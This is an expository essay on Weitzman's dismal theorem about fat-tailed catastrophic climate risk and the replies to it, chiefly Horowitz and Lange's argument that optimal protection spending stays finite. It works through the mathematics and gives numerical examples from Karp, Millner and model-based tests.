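# Horowitz and Lange's reply to Weitzman's dismal theorem

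## Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved the dismal theorem, a result in the economics of catastrophic risk, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The theorem concerns the price people today should put on a small, certain addition to future consumption. Weitzman showed that this price grows without limit if catastrophic losses have no known upper bound and their probability falls slowly enough as they get larger. An infinite price seems to call for unlimited sacrifice, but John Horowitz and Andreas Lange replied, in a three-page note first circulated in 2009, that the best amount to spend can still be finite. Their argument depends on exactly what Weitzman's price is for.

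### Risk aversion and fat tails

Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty usually uses expected utility. The analyst gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. A project is worth doing if it raises the total.

Weitzman starts from a standard utility function, U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption. Marginal utility, the welfare gained from one small extra unit of consumption, is then C^(−η). Relative risk aversion, η (eta), sets how fast marginal utility rises as people get poorer. At η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to people who have lost nine tenths of it. Because η is constant, the same rule applies at every level of consumption, so at a hundredth of today's consumption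 an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much.

This puts a great deal of weight on bad outcomes. Suppose consumption today is 1, and future consumption will also be 1 with probability 99%, but only 0.1 with probability 1%. Giving up 0.01 today lowers utility by about 0.0101. If the sacrifice adds 0.01 to future consumption whatever happens, expected future utility rises by about 0.0189 (ignoring discounting), so the trade is worthwhile. Nearly half the gain comes from the 1% case. If that case instead left people with only 0.01, the same transfer would double their consumption, and the expected gain would rise to about 0.51, roughly fifty times the utility given up today.

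So it matters how likely the very bad outcomes are. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of ever more extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially, for instance as a power of their size. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman compared a fat-tailed Pareto curve with a thin-tailed normal curve for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He set both curves to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is then 6% under the Pareto and 2% under the normal. For at least 10°C, it is 1.4% under the Pareto and less than one in a million under the normal. Under the Pareto formula in Weitzman's lecture *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), doubling the temperature divides the probability of reaching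 it by about eight, whatever the starting temperature. Data from the middle of the distribution would do little to distinguish the two curves.

### How the price becomes infinite

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Present consumption is normalized to 1. Future consumption, C, is uncertain and is measured after subtracting all damage from climate change. Weitzman works with its logarithm, Y = ln C, so Y = 0 means future consumption equals today's and Y = −4.6 means it is about a hundredth of today's. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much future utility counts now.

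What would someone give up today for a small, certain addition δ to future consumption? Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out the calculation. A sacrifice of ε leaves total welfare unchanged when

U(1 − ε) + βE[U(C + δ)] = U(1) + βE[U(C)],

where E stands for the expected value. As both amounts shrink towards zero, the ratio ε/δ approaches

E[M] = βE[C^(−η)] = βE[e^(−ηY)].

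This is the expected stochastic discount factor. In the example above, with β = 1, it equals 0.99 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 when the bad case leaves 0.1, and about 101 when the bad case leaves 0.01.

If Y follows a normal distribution with known mean μ and known standard deviation s, the price is finite and equals E[M] = β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). It rises steeply with s because the exponent contains s². With η = 2, β = 1 and μ = 1 (a typical future about 2.7 times as rich as the present), the price is 1 when s = 1, about 400 when s = 2, and nearly 9 million when s = 3.

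Weitzman then treats s as unknown. An observer has only n past observations of Y and a prior belief about s. Weitzman gives this prior the form s^(−k), arguing that it is the only form for which the choice of measuring units makes no difference. Even after the observer learns from the data, the probability density of very large values of s falls only as a power, s^(−(n+k)). Averaging the normal curves over all these possible widths produces a Student-t curve. It looks almost the same as the normal in the middle, but far out its density falls only as the distance from the centre to the power −(n+k).

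The result then depends on whether probability shrinks faster than marginal utility grows. The table shows marginal utility times the density of Y, leaving out constant factors, for η = 2 and n + k = 10. For comparison, the last column shows the same product for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Y | Consumption left | Marginal utility | Product, power tail | Product, normal tail |
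|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 22,000 | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 490 million | 0.05 | 10⁻¹³ |
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 23,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

E[M] is the sum of such products over all values of Y. With the normal tail, the products die away and the sum is finite. With the power tail, they shrink until Y = −5 and then grow without limit as Y falls further, so the sum is infinite. In general, they start growing at a distance of (n+k)/η below zero. More data move this point further out but never remove it, which is why Weitzman could say that no finite amount of evidence makes E[M] finite. But the infinity comes from absurdly low levels of consumption. With n + k = 100, the products start growing only at Y = −50, where consumption is about 2 × 10⁻²² of today's, too little to keep anyone alive.

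The normal curve is the easiest case, but Weitzman's proof covers a wide class of distributions with an unknown spread, including ones that would be bounded if the spread were known. η can also vary, as long as relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption falls to zero. Millner credits Michael Schwarz (1999) with the result about power tails and John Geweke (2001) with discovering that expected marginal utility can diverge. In Millner's view, Weitzman's contribution was to combine the two and interpret the result as a lesson about climate.

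The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) works through a simpler version in which the density of consumption C itself falls as a power, C^a, near zero. In that version, expected marginal utility is finite as long as relative risk aversion, η, is less than a + 1. With a = 1.5, for example, it is finite at η = 2 and infinite at η = 3. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite in Nordhaus's version only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's risk aversion, whereas in Weitzman's it is infinite for any positive risk aversion.

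The result also depends on the prior belief about s. Weitzman grants in a footnote that a prior which falls faster than any power would make the price finite. He answers that the price would then depend on the prior, which nobody knows. That seems right, though it changes the claim from "the price is infinite" to "the price depends on one's guess about the tail".

### A floor under consumption

Taken literally, a utility function with no lower bound has absurd consequences. Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If a strike would reduce consumption to zero, maximizing expected utility would mean paying that sum however small the chance of a strike.

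Weitzman therefore adds a lowest possible level of consumption, D (for "death"), to the model and ties it to the "value of a statistical life", the rate at which people accept money in exchange for small risks of dying. Economists have tried to measure this rate, and Weitzman's parameter λ (lambda) expresses it in multiples of a person's consumption. With λ = 100, someone would accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death in return for about a tenth more consumption.

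Give death a utility of zero, and the floor follows from λ:

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

With η = 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman took λ = 100 as a rough figure for an individual life, which makes D about 0.01. He thought λ should be much higher for the survival of civilisation, and his illustrative value of 1,000 makes D about 0.001.

With the floor, E[M] is always finite, because marginal utility can't rise above D^(−η). The theorem is that, for any given n and k, E[M] goes to infinity as λ goes to infinity. Even at finite λ, E[M] is very sensitive to λ. At η = 2 and β = 1, the ceiling on marginal utility is about 10,000 for λ = 100 and about a million for λ = 1,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the floor therefore adds roughly 10 to E[M] in the first case and roughly 1,000 in the second.

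The order of the limits matters too. E[M] converges to its true value as data accumulate with λ fixed, but grows without bound as λ rises with the data fixed. Whether the catastrophic tail dominates an actual decision depends on how much we know relative to the size of λ, which Weitzman thought could be pinned down to within a factor of ten or so at best.

### From a price to a policy

E[M] is the rate at which someone would give up present consumption for a very small, certain increase in future consumption. The derivation lets both the sacrifice and the benefit shrink to zero. The model has no variable for how much future consumption to buy, and it includes no emissions cuts or other measures that might work or fail. Nordhaus pointed out that the analysis behind the theorem contains no policies and no cost–benefit analysis. Weitzman used E[M] as a stand-in for these. In 2009 he wrote that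 other indicators, such as willingness to pay to avoid the uncertainty, give similar results. In 2011 he treated an infinite E[M] as equivalent, for his purposes, to a willingness to give up all of output. This is a big step, because someone may place unlimited value on the first unit of future consumption and still want only a finite amount.

Weitzman still drew lessons for climate policy, because he did not think they depended on the infinity. "We would not pay an infinite amount" to remove the tail, he conceded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and by 2011 he was calling infinity a "side show". His complaint was about robustness. He argued in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009) that an analyst who knows the tail is thin can cut it off somewhere and be confident of having lost little. With a fat tail the analyst cannot be confident of that, so a study that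 leaves out the worst cases without saying so may have determined its result by that choice.

One of his examples uses finite numbers to show the problem. If there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with η = 2, λ = 1,000 and no discounting, society would pay at most 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. With λ = 100, it would pay at most 33%. We cannot determine from data which λ is right for the end of civilisation.

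Weitzman also thought that climate change was unusually exposed to this problem. The damage function in a leading climate-economy model, which its makers had never meant for extreme temperatures, implied that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19%. That loss two centuries from now would be equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year instead of 2%. With damages that mild, the tail hardly matters, whatever its shape. Past experience gives little help, because carbon dioxide had passed 390 parts per million by 2011 and had never exceeded 300 in the previous 800,000 years. Waiting to see is also risky, because if the concentration peaked at 800 and all emissions then stopped, it would still be around 650 a century later.

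Whether climate damages have a tail of the required kind is partly an empirical question. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates the tail fatness of the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more tonne of emissions) in three widely used models. Two of the models gave no support to the theorem, and the third supported it at low discount rates. Previously published estimates of the social cost of carbon gave it qualified support. These results are fairly weak evidence against assuming that the theorem applies, because a model with mild damages at high temperatures will tend to have a thin tail even if the real tail is fat.

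Weitzman drew modest conclusions from the theorem. He wanted more caution about emissions, more research on the extremes and less on the most likely outcomes, and serious study of geoengineering as an emergency measure. He thought the direction of this advice was clear, but he offered no figure for how far to go and admitted that the theorem gave no easy answer to "how much catastrophe insurance to buy".

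## Horowitz and Lange's argument that the best amount to spend is finite

Horowitz and Lange reply to Weitzman largely by adding the missing variable, the amount of protection to buy. In *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (2014), they concluded that society should devote only a finite amount of resources to protection whenever E[M] is the right price to use. Before the note appeared in *Energy Economics*, economists had been citing it for years as a University of Maryland manuscript called "What's wrong with infinity?". Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, dates the manuscript to 2008, while McKitrick (2012), in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, dates it to 2009.

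E[M] is the right price only for a sure transfer, meaning spending that adds a known amount to future consumption whatever happens. According to the note's abstract, if the return on protection varies with the outcome, it has to be analyzed jointly with the marginal utility of consumption.

McKitrick describes two steps in the manuscript. The first is that E[M] can't be unbounded as long as people have some safe investment with a return above zero. The second is that only an infinitesimal transfer into a world with no consumption has infinite value. Any larger transfer gives the people in that world something to consume, so their marginal utility is finite. Millner provides the equations and an existence proof for the case where a unit given up today becomes exactly one unit later. Adding a safe return R to Millner's equations gives the following argument.

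### The argument step by step

Suppose people can give up an amount a of present consumption, which is 1, and that each unit given up adds R to future consumption C in every outcome. Total welfare is then

W(a) = U(1 − a) + βE[U(C + Ra)].

Giving up slightly more lowers present welfare by U′(1 − a) and raises expected future welfare by βR·E[U′(C + Ra)], where U′ is marginal utility. People should keep giving up more as long as the gain exceeds the loss.

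Under the conditions of the dismal theorem, the gain is infinite at a = 0, so spending nothing is a mistake. But we can infer very little from this about how much to spend, because a curve can be infinitely steep at its start and still rise only a short way. The square root of a, for example, has an infinite slope at a = 0, yet it is only 0.1 when a = 0.01.

Once people have transferred some amount a, the worst possible outcome leaves them Ra instead of nothing. Marginal utility therefore can't exceed (Ra)^(−η) in any outcome. With η = 2 and R = 1, a transfer of 0.1 caps it at 100. This cap makes the expected gain from transferring more finite, however fat the tail is.

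The cost, meanwhile, goes up. As a approaches 1, people today have almost nothing left, and their own marginal utility goes to infinity. Millner turns this into a proof by looking at the gain minus the cost:

F(a) = βR·E[U′(C + Ra)] − U′(1 − a).

F is plus infinity at a = 0 and minus infinity at a = 1. In between it is continuous, and it falls throughout because each extra unit spent helps the future less and hurts the present more. So it crosses zero exactly once, at the optimal level of spending. The proof assumes that marginal utility is continuous, infinite at zero consumption and finite everywhere else, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail.

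Setting F(a) to zero and rearranging gives

βE[U′(C + Ra)] / U′(1 − a) = 1/R.

The left side is E[M], recalculated after the transfer. E[M] may be infinite before anyone has spent anything, but it equals 1/R once people have spent the best amount. A safe investment keeps the price bounded because, if E[M] were above 1/R, people would want to invest more, and investing more would lower E[M].

The proof shows that the best amount to spend is less than everything. "Finite" is a slightly odd word for this conclusion, since nobody in the model could spend more than 1 anyway.

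It's also possible to say how far below everything the best amount must be. Take R = 1. Because C is never negative, the expected marginal utility after the transfer is at most a^(−η), and putting this into the condition above gives

a/(1 − a) ≤ β^(1/η).

This holds for every distribution of C. With no discounting (β = 1), optimal spending is at most half of present consumption, because beyond that point the people giving would be poorer than the people receiving. With β = 0.01 and η = 2, it is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Spending reaches these limits only if future people are certain to have nothing of their own.

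The limit of one half depends on R = 1. For other returns, the right side becomes β^(1/η) × R^((1−η)/η), which rises as R falls if η is above 1. If 99% of every transfer is wasted (R = 0.01), with β = 1 and η = 2, the limit rises to about 91%. That is still less than everything, but it allows an extreme sacrifice.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose C is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that the future is never richer than the present and may have almost nothing. Let η = 2 and R = 1. Then E[M] at zero spending is infinite. (The distribution of ln C is thinner-tailed than Weitzman's, but the same infinity appears, and the bound above covers both.)

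After a transfer of a, expected marginal utility is 1/(a(1 + a)). It is about 99 when a = 0.01, about 9 when a = 0.1, and 2.25 when a = 1/3. The condition for the best amount becomes

β(1 − a)² = a(1 + a).

With β = 1, the solution is exactly a = 1/3. At β = 0.1, equivalent to discounting future welfare at about 1.15% a year for two centuries, optimal spending is about 7.9% of present consumption. At β = 0.01, or about 2.3% a year, it is about 1%. E[M] at zero spending is infinite in all three cases, so we can't use it to determine whether to spend a third of present consumption or a hundredth.

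Changing the safe return makes less difference. With β = 1, quadrupling R to 4 lowers optimal spending from 33% to 26%, and cutting R to 0.01 raises it to 38%. The last figure is strange, because giving up 38% of present consumption would then provide the future with less than 0.4% of present consumption. It arises because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so even a tiny guaranteed amount is worth a great deal. The argument shows that Weitzman's assumptions give a sensible-looking optimum in many cases, but not that the assumptions are sensible.

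### Three meanings of "willingness to pay"

Economists in this debate have used "willingness to pay" for very different quantities. E[M] at zero spending is the price per unit for the first tiny transfer. Maximum willingness to pay is the most someone would give up for a stated benefit. Optimal spending is the amount someone would choose to spend if they could buy any amount.

With the same uniform distribution, β = 1 and R = 1, but η lowered to 1.5, E[M] at zero is still infinite. If people are offered a fixed package that adds a third of a unit to future consumption for certain, it raises their expected future utility from −4 to about −2.31. Giving up 71% of present consumption would lower present utility by the same amount, so 71% is the most they would pay for the package. If they can instead choose the amount and pay one unit for each unit delivered, they spend about 32%. The two percentages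 are consistent because a third of a unit then costs only a third of a unit, and people don't have to pay the most they would be willing to pay.

At η = 2 the gap is wider. Expected future utility without protection is minus infinity, and any sure addition makes it finite. People would therefore accept any sacrifice short of everything to get the package, or even one a million times smaller, but optimal spending is still one third.

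The example with η = 1.5 shows that E[M] can be infinite without people being willing to pay all of output, although Weitzman treated the two as equivalent. In Weitzman's own set-up both hold when η is above 1, because a power tail on the logarithm of consumption makes expected utility minus infinity. Even there, the bound above applies to sure transfers. With β = 1 and R = 1, people who would give up everything for protection if necessary should choose to spend no more than half.

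Critics of the theorem have mixed up these quantities too. In a later version of *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick considers a future in which consumption could be anywhere from 95% below today's level to 50% above it. With η = 2 and β = 0.01, E[M] is 0.133, which McKitrick reads as a willingness to pay 13.3% of current income for insurance. But 0.133 is the amount of present consumption people would give up for each small unit of future consumption, not a share of income. If it takes one present unit to provide one future unit, the best amount to spend is zero, because people would give up only 0.133 units.

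### Karp's version

Larry Karp, an economist at Berkeley, restated and extended the manuscript's point in 2009. Karp distinguishes several readings of the dismal theorem. Karp accepts the reading that not knowing the distribution of future consumption can greatly increase the value of a sure transfer. Another reading is that society should make essentially any sacrifice to deliver one sure unit to the future. Karp rejects this as obviously wrong, because even without discounting nobody would transfer more than half of what they have.

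Karp spends most time on the reading that the theorem undermines cost–benefit analysis. On this view, an analyst has to modify the model to make E[M] finite, the answer depends heavily on which modification they choose, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Karp replies that the analyst doesn't need E[M] at zero. Using it to value a policy of any real size is like estimating the height of a curve from its slope at the one point where the slope is infinite. Karp found Horowitz and Lange's simple treatment more helpful than Nordhaus's simulations of extreme damages, which contained no uncertainty and so didn't really address a theorem about uncertainty.

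In Karp's example, consumption a century from now will be either the same as today or, with probability p, zero. E[M] at a transfer of zero is infinite for any positive p, but the best sure transfer is finite. With η = 2 and p = 5%, it is 13% of present consumption if people discount future welfare at 1% a year, and 21% if they discount it at 0.1%.

Karp used this example to dispute the claim, which even Nordhaus had accepted, that discounting is a "second-order issue" when catastrophe is possible. He compared the percentage change in the best transfer after a 1% change in the discount rate with the change after a 1% change in p, the probability of catastrophe. With p = 5%, the discount rate matters more whenever it is above 0.74% a year. At a discount rate of 0.1%, p matters about six times as much. Karp regarded such low rates as a trivial case, because a 1% change in a rate close to zero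 is tiny.

This refutes the claim that catastrophe always matters far more than discounting, but comparing 1% changes slightly overstates the discount rate's relative importance. The rates that Karp considers run from 0.1% to 3%, a factor of 30, whereas an estimate of the chance of total ruin could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Solving Karp's equation over such ranges gives a more even result, in which both matter a lot. With p = 5%, raising the discount rate from 0.1% to 3% reduces the best transfer from 21% to about 5%. With a discount rate of 1%, raising p from 0.1% to 10% increases it from about 2% to about 17%.

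### Weitzman's reply about sensitivity

Weitzman gave his best answer to this argument in his 2009 reply to Nordhaus, not in a response to Horowitz and Lange. He argued that no matter how an analyst removes the infinity, willingness to pay is finite but very large, and its size "depends sensitively upon obscure details" of how the analyst thinned the tail.

In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), Weitzman later called the infinite result "absurd" and said Millner's overall assessment of the criticisms was fair, but he still argued that the price of carbon depends on where an analyst cuts off a fat tail.

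For sure transfers, we can use the earlier uniform example, with η = 2, β = 1 and R = 1, to check how much of the price's sensitivity optimal spending shares. If we cut off the tail at a lowest level of consumption D, so that C lies between D and 1, E[M] at zero is 1/D and optimal spending is (1 − D)/(3 + D).

| Lowest consumption, D | E[M] at zero spending | Maximum willingness to pay for a sure third of a unit | Optimal spending |
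|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 57% | 29.0% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 77% | 32.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 85% | 33.3% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% | 33.3% |

Weitzman is right that the price depends heavily on the floor D, rising tenfold each time D falls by a factor of ten. Maximum willingness to pay depends on D much less, and optimal spending hardly changes. An analyst who doesn't know whether D is 0.01 or 0.001 would be wrong about the best amount to spend by less than half a percentage point.

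This test is fairly easy to pass with the uniform distribution, because very low consumption is quite likely. It is harder to pass in Karp's two-outcome example if the catastrophe is rare. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand and leaves consumption of D instead of nothing, with a discount rate of 1% a year for a century. If D is 0.1, E[M] at zero is about 0.4, so the best sure transfer at R = 1 is zero. If D is 0.01, E[M] is about 4 and the best transfer is 1.3% of present consumption. If D is 0.001, E[M] rises to about 370, but the best transfer rises only to 2.2%. Removing the floor makes E[M] infinite and raises the best transfer to 2.3%.

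So the cutoff can affect the decision, and in this case it determines whether to spend anything. But it matters when the catastrophe is moderately deep and stops mattering in the far tail, where Weitzman expected the trouble to be worst, because a sure transfer guarantees a minimum level of future consumption. Once people are certain to have at least 2% of today's consumption, it makes little difference whether they would otherwise have had a thousandth or a millionth of that.

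However, the best transfer in Karp's equation depends heavily on p, the probability of catastrophe, and past data give little information about p when the event has never happened. Weitzman's complaint that cost–benefit analysis rests on guesses about rare disasters is therefore still partly valid, although for a sure transfer, guesses about how likely the disaster is matter much more than guesses about how close to zero it would push consumption.

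All of these results hold only if the transfer arrives in full in the worst outcomes. Millner considers this a very strong assumption for climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of emissions policies.

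## When protection may fail in the worst outcomes

Most real protection isn't fully effective in every outcome. A sea wall, for example, works only until the sea rises above it. For such cases, Horowitz and Lange consider the joint distribution of marginal utility and the return on protection, though they grant that the challenges for cost–benefit analysis remain in some situations.

### Why the return and marginal utility have to be multiplied

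Let r be the amount that one more unit of spending adds to future consumption, which may differ from one outcome to another. The first unit spent is then worth

E[M × r] = βE[C^(−η) × r]

units of present consumption, and it is worth spending if this is more than 1. For a sure transfer, r is the same in every outcome, so the expression reduces to E[M] times the safe return. The finance economist Ian Martin calls the condition that the expected product equals 1 the fundamental equation of asset pricing, so this part of the note applies a standard result.

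Knowing E[M] and the average return isn't enough to value a project. Suppose again that future consumption is 1 with probability 99% and 0.01 with probability 1%, with η = 2 and β = 1. A project that pays one unit in both cases is worth about 101. If it pays one unit in the good case and nothing in the bad one, its average return is almost the same, but it is worth only 0.99, slightly less than it costs. A project that pays one unit only in the bad case has a 99% chance of paying nothing, but it is worth 100.

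The same thing happens in the earlier example where C is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In that example, E[M] was infinite and the best sure transfer was a third of present consumption. Now suppose that a unit of spending adds one unit to future consumption if C is above 0.1, and nothing otherwise. The first unit is worth 1/0.1 − 1 = 9, which is finite because the infinity came entirely from outcomes in which this spending does nothing. Optimal spending falls to about 27% of present consumption, and cutting off the tail anywhere below 0.1 does not change it.

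Proportional protection is more troublesome. Suppose that spending a raises future consumption from C to C(1 + a), so that r = C. The marginal benefit is

E[1/C] / (1 + a)²,

which is infinite at every a. There is no best amount short of everything, because however much people have already given up, giving up a little more still looks worthwhile. Unlike a sure transfer, proportional protection adds almost nothing in the worst outcomes.

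Cutting off the tail at a minimum consumption level, D, makes the answer finite. The table compares optimal spending on the two kinds of protection when C is uniformly distributed between D and 1.

| Lowest consumption, D | Sure transfer, η = 2 | Proportional protection, η = 2 | Proportional protection, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 23% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 37% | 65% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 45% | 82% |
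| 0.000001 | 33% | 58% | 98% |

So the share of present consumption to spend is again sensitive to the cutoff D, although it wasn't when the transfer was certain. At η = 2 the sensitivity is fairly mild, since D has to fall by a factor of a thousand to raise the share from 45% to 58%. At η = 3 it is severe, and an analyst who can't tell whether D is a hundredth or a millionth doesn't know whether to spend two thirds of present consumption or nearly all of it.

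Proportional protection doesn't always cause this problem. At η = 1.5, E[M] is still infinite with D = 0, but the best amount of proportional protection is an unremarkable 23%. Multiplying marginal utility by C makes the product grow more slowly near zero, which keeps the benefit finite for any η below 2 if the distribution is uniform. With Weitzman's much fatter tail, the benefit is infinite for any η above 1.

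The table also shows that, at D = 0.001 and η = 2, people should spend more on proportional protection than on sure transfers, even though the first unit of proportional protection is worth about 7 and the first sure unit is worth 1,000. A small sure transfer removes most of the danger, so further units soon add little. The value of adding more proportional protection falls only slightly because the danger never goes away.

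### Tail-hedge discounting

In *Tail-Hedge Discounting and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Weitzman (2013) treats the question of how much cutting emissions is worth when things go badly as a problem about discount rates. He splits a project's benefits into a part that is independent of how the economy does and a part that is proportional to total consumption. The proportional part's share of the expected benefit is the project's "real-project gamma". A project with a low gamma still yields benefits in a disaster, so it is a hedge against the bad tail.

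Weitzman discounts the independent part at 1% a year, roughly the historical return on safe assets, and the proportional part at 7%, roughly the return on American shares. A benefit 150 years away is worth over 8,000 times as much at 1% as at 7%. For a project with proportional share s, the discount factor after t years is

(1 − s)e^(−0.01t) + s·e^(−0.07t).

The part discounted at 7% soon shrinks to almost nothing, so the effective rate approaches 1%. With s at one half, the effective rate starts at 4% and falls to 1.7% for benefits a century away.

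The size of the proportional share makes a large difference to the social cost of carbon. In 2010 a US government working group estimated it at $21 per ton of carbon dioxide, using a constant discount rate of 3%. A starting rate of 3% corresponds to a proportional share of one third, and with the declining rates that share implies, the same models give $183. They give $45 for a share of five sixths and $1 for a fully proportional project.

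Weitzman admits that nobody knows the right share for emissions cuts. In standard climate-economy models, damage is a percentage of output and faster growth brings more emissions, which implies a high share. A model that gave more weight to climate disasters would imply a lower share, because cutting emissions would then help most when people were poorest. Weitzman suggests starting the discussion at one half.

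The approach is useful because it turns the joint-distribution condition into one number that people can debate. But its results are finite because the two rates come from market history, which contains no catastrophe of the kind the dismal theorem concerns. A 7% return reflects booms and recessions, not a future in which consumption might fall by 99%. That is why fully proportional protection is nearly worthless in these figures but calls for enormous sacrifices in the last column of the table above.

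### Millner's extension of the theorem

Millner puts policy into Weitzman's model in a different way. Spending on abatement (cutting emissions) doesn't hand anyone consumption. It changes the probability of each level of warming. If q(C; a) is the distribution of future consumption when people spend a, they choose a to maximize

U(1 − a) + β∫U(C) q(C; a) dC.

Whether this has an ordinary solution depends on very high temperatures, where Millner makes three assumptions:

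- Damage grows as a power of warming, so consumption falls as T^(−γ), where T is the rise in temperature.
- Utility has the same form as in Weitzman's model, so for η above 1 the loss of utility grows as T^(γ(η−1)).
- The probability density of T falls as T^(−g(a)), where g(a) stays the same or rises as people spend more.

Temperatures near T then contribute an amount proportional to T^(γ(η−1) − g(a)) to the marginal benefit of abatement, apart from a logarithm that grows too slowly to matter. Adding up these contributions over all high temperatures gives a finite total only if the exponent is below −1, which means

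g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1).

The left side measures how fast the probability of extreme warming falls as the warming increases, and the right side measures how fast the harm grows. With η = 2 and γ = 2, for example, g(a) has to be above 3.

If g(a) is above this threshold at every level of spending, the benefits of abatement are finite and cost–benefit analysis works as usual.

If g(a) instead starts below the threshold and passes it once spending reaches some level d, the best amount to spend is more than d, and ordinary costs and benefits determine how much more. For example, if g(a) were 2 + 5a and the threshold were 3, people should spend more than a fifth of present consumption. Karp's sure transfers behave similarly, because the infinity disappears once people have spent something.

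The dismal possibility is that g(a) is below the threshold however much people spend. The marginal benefit is then infinite at every a, so nothing short of spending everything satisfies the condition for an optimum. Strictly speaking, expected welfare doesn't exist in this case. Millner avoids this problem by capping the temperature and then raising the cap. If the best amount converges as the cap rises, it converges to everything, just as the proportional columns in the table approach 100%.

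To see which case might apply, Millner uses a theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity from the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. Its density falls as T^(−2), so g = 2. If γ is 2, as in Nordhaus's DICE model, welfare converges only if η is below 1.5. If γ is 6.7, as Weitzman estimated, η has to be below 1.15. Weitzman considers η = 2 plausible, but that is above both limits.

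Abatement may be unable to change this. In Roe and Baker's model, the fat tail comes from uncertainty about climate feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes a darker surface and so causes more warming. Halving the heating effect of carbon dioxide would halve the warming in every outcome, and so halve the chance of passing any given extreme temperature. That is a real benefit, but the density would still fall as T^(−2). Given power-law damage, halving the warming raises consumption by the same percentage in all the very hot outcomes, so the protection is again proportional.

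Still, the dismal result holds in fewer cases in Millner's version than in Weitzman's. With g = 2 and γ = 2, E[M] is infinite for any η of 0.5 or more, but the benefit of abatement becomes infinite only when η reaches 1.5. Between these values, an analyst who used E[M] would wrongly conclude that the benefit was infinite.

### Whether warming has a power-law tail

With DICE's damage function, consumption falls by 99% only at about 187°C of warming, so the infinity in that version comes from physically meaningless temperatures. With Weitzman's steeper function, the same loss occurs at about 12°C. Millner finds the DICE function implausibly flat because it puts the loss from 5°C of warming at only 6.5% of output, even though the last ice age was about 5°C colder than today.

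There is also a physical reason to doubt the power law. Climate sensitivity measures warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and the time this takes grows with the square of the sensitivity. In a simple model that Millner discusses, warming t years after a doubling of carbon dioxide can't exceed a constant times √t, however high the sensitivity is. So the temperature distribution at any given date has no fat tail. Millner also notes that a common alternative to Weitzman's prior, the maximum-entropy prior, produces a thin tail.

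Millner doesn't think these points rescue ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Standard damage functions leave people with some consumption at any temperature, even one at which blood would boil. If consumption instead reaches zero at some finite temperature, the limit on warming will eventually rise above that temperature, and there will be some chance of zero consumption. For η of 1 or more, any such chance makes expected utility minus infinity.

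This answer succeeds, but it gives up a lot of the original theorem. The shape of the tail and learning from limited data no longer matter. The answer keeps only the assumption behind Nordhaus's asteroid example, that zero consumption is infinitely bad.

### Numerical tests

Economists have also looked for the theorem's effects in detailed climate-economy models. In *Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk*, Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2011) gave DICE 1,000 possible values of climate sensitivity, up to 25°C, and found the carbon tax that maximized expected utility across all of them. Because a model with a finite number of outcomes can't produce an infinite expectation, they widened the distribution step by step to see whether the best tax rose at an increasing rate.

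The initial carbon tax rose more and more slowly as the variance of climate sensitivity increased, staying between about $32 and $33.50 per tonne of carbon as the variance went from 0.01 to 5.5. The increase was still slowing when the analysis included sensitivities of up to 500°C. With Weitzman's steeper damage function, though, the slowing was barely visible. The main result also depends heavily on DICE's mild damages, under which even 25°C of warming would reduce output by only 64%.

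When Hwang and colleagues raised risk aversion above 3, the best tax fell as uncertainty grew. Cutting emissions did little to prevent the worst futures in the model, so the best response was to consume more in the meantime. They also argue that protection can itself cause catastrophic harm, because ending fossil fuel use within 50 days would cause widespread starvation. An infinite benefit would then have to be weighed against harm that might also be infinite.

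David Anthoff and Richard Tol got a less reassuring result from FUND, another climate-economy model. In *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, which shares its main title with the DICE study, they found that a tax of $120 per tonne of carbon in 2010 maximized expected welfare. But they also found signs that expected welfare existed only because they had run the model a finite number of times.

Their later *Testing the dismal theorem* examines the tail directly, with 100,000 runs of each of three models. Each run gives a social cost of carbon, which combines the damage from one more tonne with a discount factor that depends on economic growth, so it matches E[M × r] much better than E[M]. Anthoff and Tol then estimate a tail index, the power at which the probability of larger values falls. If the index is below 1, the expected social cost of carbon is infinite.

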